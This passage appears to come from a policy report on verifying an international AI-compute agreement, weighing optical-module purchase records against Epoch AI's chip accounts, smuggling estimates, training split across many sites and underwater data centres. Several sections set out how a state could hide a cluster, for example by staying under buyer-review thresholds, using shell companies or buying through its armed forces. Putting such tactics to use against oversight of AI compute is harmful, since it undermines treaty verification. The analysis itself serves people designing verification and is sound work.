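Among the tests on optics, only the review of individual buyers works at cluster sizes similar to those for satellite searches. With a threshold of 10,000 modules a year, it would cover clusters of 4,000 to 9,500 accelerators, depending on the design. Using both methods makes more sense than choosing the one with the lower size limit, because they fail for different reasons. Satellite searches can miss a cluster with disguised cooling towers, but its owner has still ordered the modules. If the owner stockpiled modules years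 ago, the buyer review can miss the cluster, which still has to get rid of its heat.

### How complete the chip accounts are

Chip records might make both methods unnecessary if they were complete. Epoch AI has traced all but 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The 20.2 million is probably in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI puts total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. If so, there are fewer physical chips.

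Epoch AI's method is a sensible way to study the industry, but "traced" is too exact a word for it, because nobody has followed individual chips to a building. Its *Methodology* describes a calculation that starts from chip makers' revenue and the average prices of their chips, then divides the total among owners. NVIDIA has told investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates, with 21 per cent of the revenue for Microsoft and about 13 per cent for Meta in 2025, and checks the result against the companies' capital spending.

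Small errors in such an account can be as large as a hidden cluster. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A 1 per cent error in their combined total would be about 142,000 H100-equivalents (own arithmetic: 20 million × 0.71 × 0.01). Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports a larger error, found in April 2026. Epoch AI had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, about the size of the largest hidden cluster that Koopmanschap and Barten think possible.

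Most of the chips without a named owner probably have legitimate owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, government-backed projects, ordinary businesses and national laboratories. It also explains that the accounts usually record a sale when the chip maker delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and do not show which country the chips are in. Assuming chips take three months to go into service, Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. A diversion could go unnoticed for months among chips in transit or awaiting installation.

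### The argument for tracking chips

Scher and Thiergart think verifiers should concentrate on chips rather than data centres, mainly because a violator could spread training over many small sites. A state could split 100,000 H100s into 20 clusters of 5,000, each drawing about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They believe a state could probably hide each cluster if it had the chips. Many H100s can run with ordinary air cooling, and the world already has hundreds of data centres above 10 megawatts that could house them.

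Their other two reasons are practical. An agreement would regulate AI chips, but most data centres contain none, and some run classified government systems that no state would want foreigners to inspect. Chips also come from a narrow supply chain, with fewer than 20 important factories. They still recommend monitoring data centres, because they consider chip tracking more reliable but not sufficient.

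Scher and Thiergart do not discuss transceivers in this argument, but their reasoning mostly counts against relying on them as evidence, since ordinary data centres also buy transceivers and many more companies make them.

Module records therefore help mainly where chip records have gaps, and the gaps are substantial. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate is uncertain partly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's median assumption, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators and journalists have detected a quarter of the smuggling.

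World shipment totals for modules could not have filled this gap, and only records that name buyers would have helped. The estimate corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips. At 2.5 modules each, they would have needed some 1.2 million modules, or less than 2 per cent of what suppliers shipped in 2024 and 2025 (own arithmetic).

### Whether optics are an independent record

A second record is most useful when it fails independently of the first. Suppose chip records miss 30 per cent of hidden clusters and optics records miss half. If the failures are independent, 15 per cent of the clusters escape both. If everyone who evades the chip records also hides the modules through the same channel, 30 per cent escape both and the optics records add nothing. If only half of them do, and the optics records miss half of the rest, 22.5 per cent escape both (own arithmetic).

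The most accurate of these depends on whom the buyer is hiding from. A company in China that buys smuggled H100s is evading American export controls. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is legal inside China, where journalists found dozens of dealers openly offering them. The company has little reason to disguise its order for modules, which it can place with a Chinese supplier. The two records are then fairly independent, but the useful one, the module order, is in China, where American investigators cannot demand it.

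Under an international agreement, inspectors could see records of both chip and optics purchases, so a buyer hiding a cluster would try to disguise both. A shell company that orders servers can also order the switches and transceivers, perhaps from the same system maker. A state could hide the purchases more thoroughly by having its own suppliers leave the orders out of their records. Optics records are therefore most independent of chip records when smugglers have concentrated on hiding the chips, and least independent when a government controls the whole supply chain.

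The violator has to make more people keep the secret, because chip dealers, module makers, switch makers and shippers each have staff who might notice something odd. But a state could buy everything through an organisation whose purchases are already secret, such as its armed forces.

Analysts can also destroy the independence themselves by estimating how many modules a company needs from the number of chips they think it has. Any error in the chip estimate then carries over into the module estimate. They should count each from its own suppliers' records and then compare the results. Two analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, did something similar when they estimated China's computing power, not sharing their numbers until both had finished. One counted chips and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much computing China's AI companies needed and got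 2.8 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* still warns that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Close agreement between two estimates can also be weak evidence if both are vague. Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways, from chips leaving legal channels and from dealers' sales in China. The middle estimates were 530,000 H100-equivalents (with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million) and 700,000 (230,000 to 2.3 million). These ranges are so wide that they could have overlapped even if one middle estimate had been several times the other.

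### Training spread over many sites

Splitting a cluster reduces the number of modules somewhat, but mostly it divides the purchase into smaller orders. Each of Scher and Thiergart's 20 sites of 5,000 accelerators is small enough for a two-tier network, which needs 12,500 modules on NVIDIA's plan. Together the sites need 250,000, compared with 350,000 for a single three-tier cluster. Linking the sites would add only about 1,000 modules of 800G in total, plus the long-distance equipment between them, if each site could send data out at 1 per cent of its accelerators' combined network speed (own arithmetic).

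If all 20 sites were in the medium-sized market, the national test would detect the purchase about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the single cluster. If they were in 20 countries, it would detect almost none of them. The review of individual buyers would also miss a site with the low-optics design, which needs only about 5,250 modules including spares, below the 10,000-module threshold. To catch it, inspectors would have to lower the threshold to 5,000 and review up to 5,000 buyers instead of 2,500, and they would still miss slightly smaller sites (own arithmetic).

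Much smaller sites could reduce the total further. Seventy-two accelerators in one rack can communicate entirely over copper, so an owner who spread 100,000 accelerators across about 1,400 such racks, each at its own site, would need almost no optical modules for the back-end networks (own arithmetic). Training would then have to run over slow links between 1,400 sites, which is far harder than joining 20 well-connected ones.

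Scher and Thiergart's evidence for spread-out training dates from 2024. By then, Google had trained its Gemini models across several data centres, but with fast connections between them. Methods that exchange data less often had worked mainly in smaller experiments. Scher and Thiergart expected these methods to work at larger scale and argued that a state could easily accept a penalty, using 30 per cent as an illustration rather than a measured figure. If the state made up for that penalty by adding chips rather than training for longer, the 20 sites would need 325,000 modules instead of 250,000, and most of the saving in optics would disappear (own arithmetic: 250,000 × 1.3).

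More sites also give inspectors more chances to find one. If each of 20 sites had an independent 10 per cent chance of discovery, inspectors would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one (own arithmetic: 1 − 0.9²⁰). The real figure is probably lower, because a competent state would use the same disguise everywhere. But one discovered site could lead investigators to the others if the sites shared a supplier or a fibre network.

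### Data centres under the sea

An underwater cluster is an extreme case of a facility that sensors would struggle to find but purchases might reveal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers 100,000 H100-equivalents in 75 to 100 sealed pods about 35 metres down. In most coastal waters, currents would disperse the heat before it noticeably warmed the surface. Microphones could pick up the transformers' hum from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometres away, so they would usually have to be inside the country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies.

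Construction would be much harder to hide. The pods need steel hulls of the kind submarine yards make, and only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. Around 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables such a cluster needs. Monitors can follow these ships by their tracking signals and radar satellite. Teague and colleagues therefore think discovery is most likely during construction or maintenance, although a cable laid before the agreement would not reveal the cluster.

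Transceivers make maintenance a particular problem because staff often have to unplug, clean or replace them by hand. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 47 a day (own arithmetic), though many would not need a repair by hand. The owner could install spare links instead of sending divers or lifting pods, but would then have to buy more transceivers.

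Teague and colleagues think underwater sites are much less likely than mines or ordinary industrial buildings. A cluster disguised as a factory needs no submarine yard or cable ship, and its equipment can arrive in normal deliveries. Monitors would have to distinguish its orders for chips, switches and modules from those of ordinary businesses.
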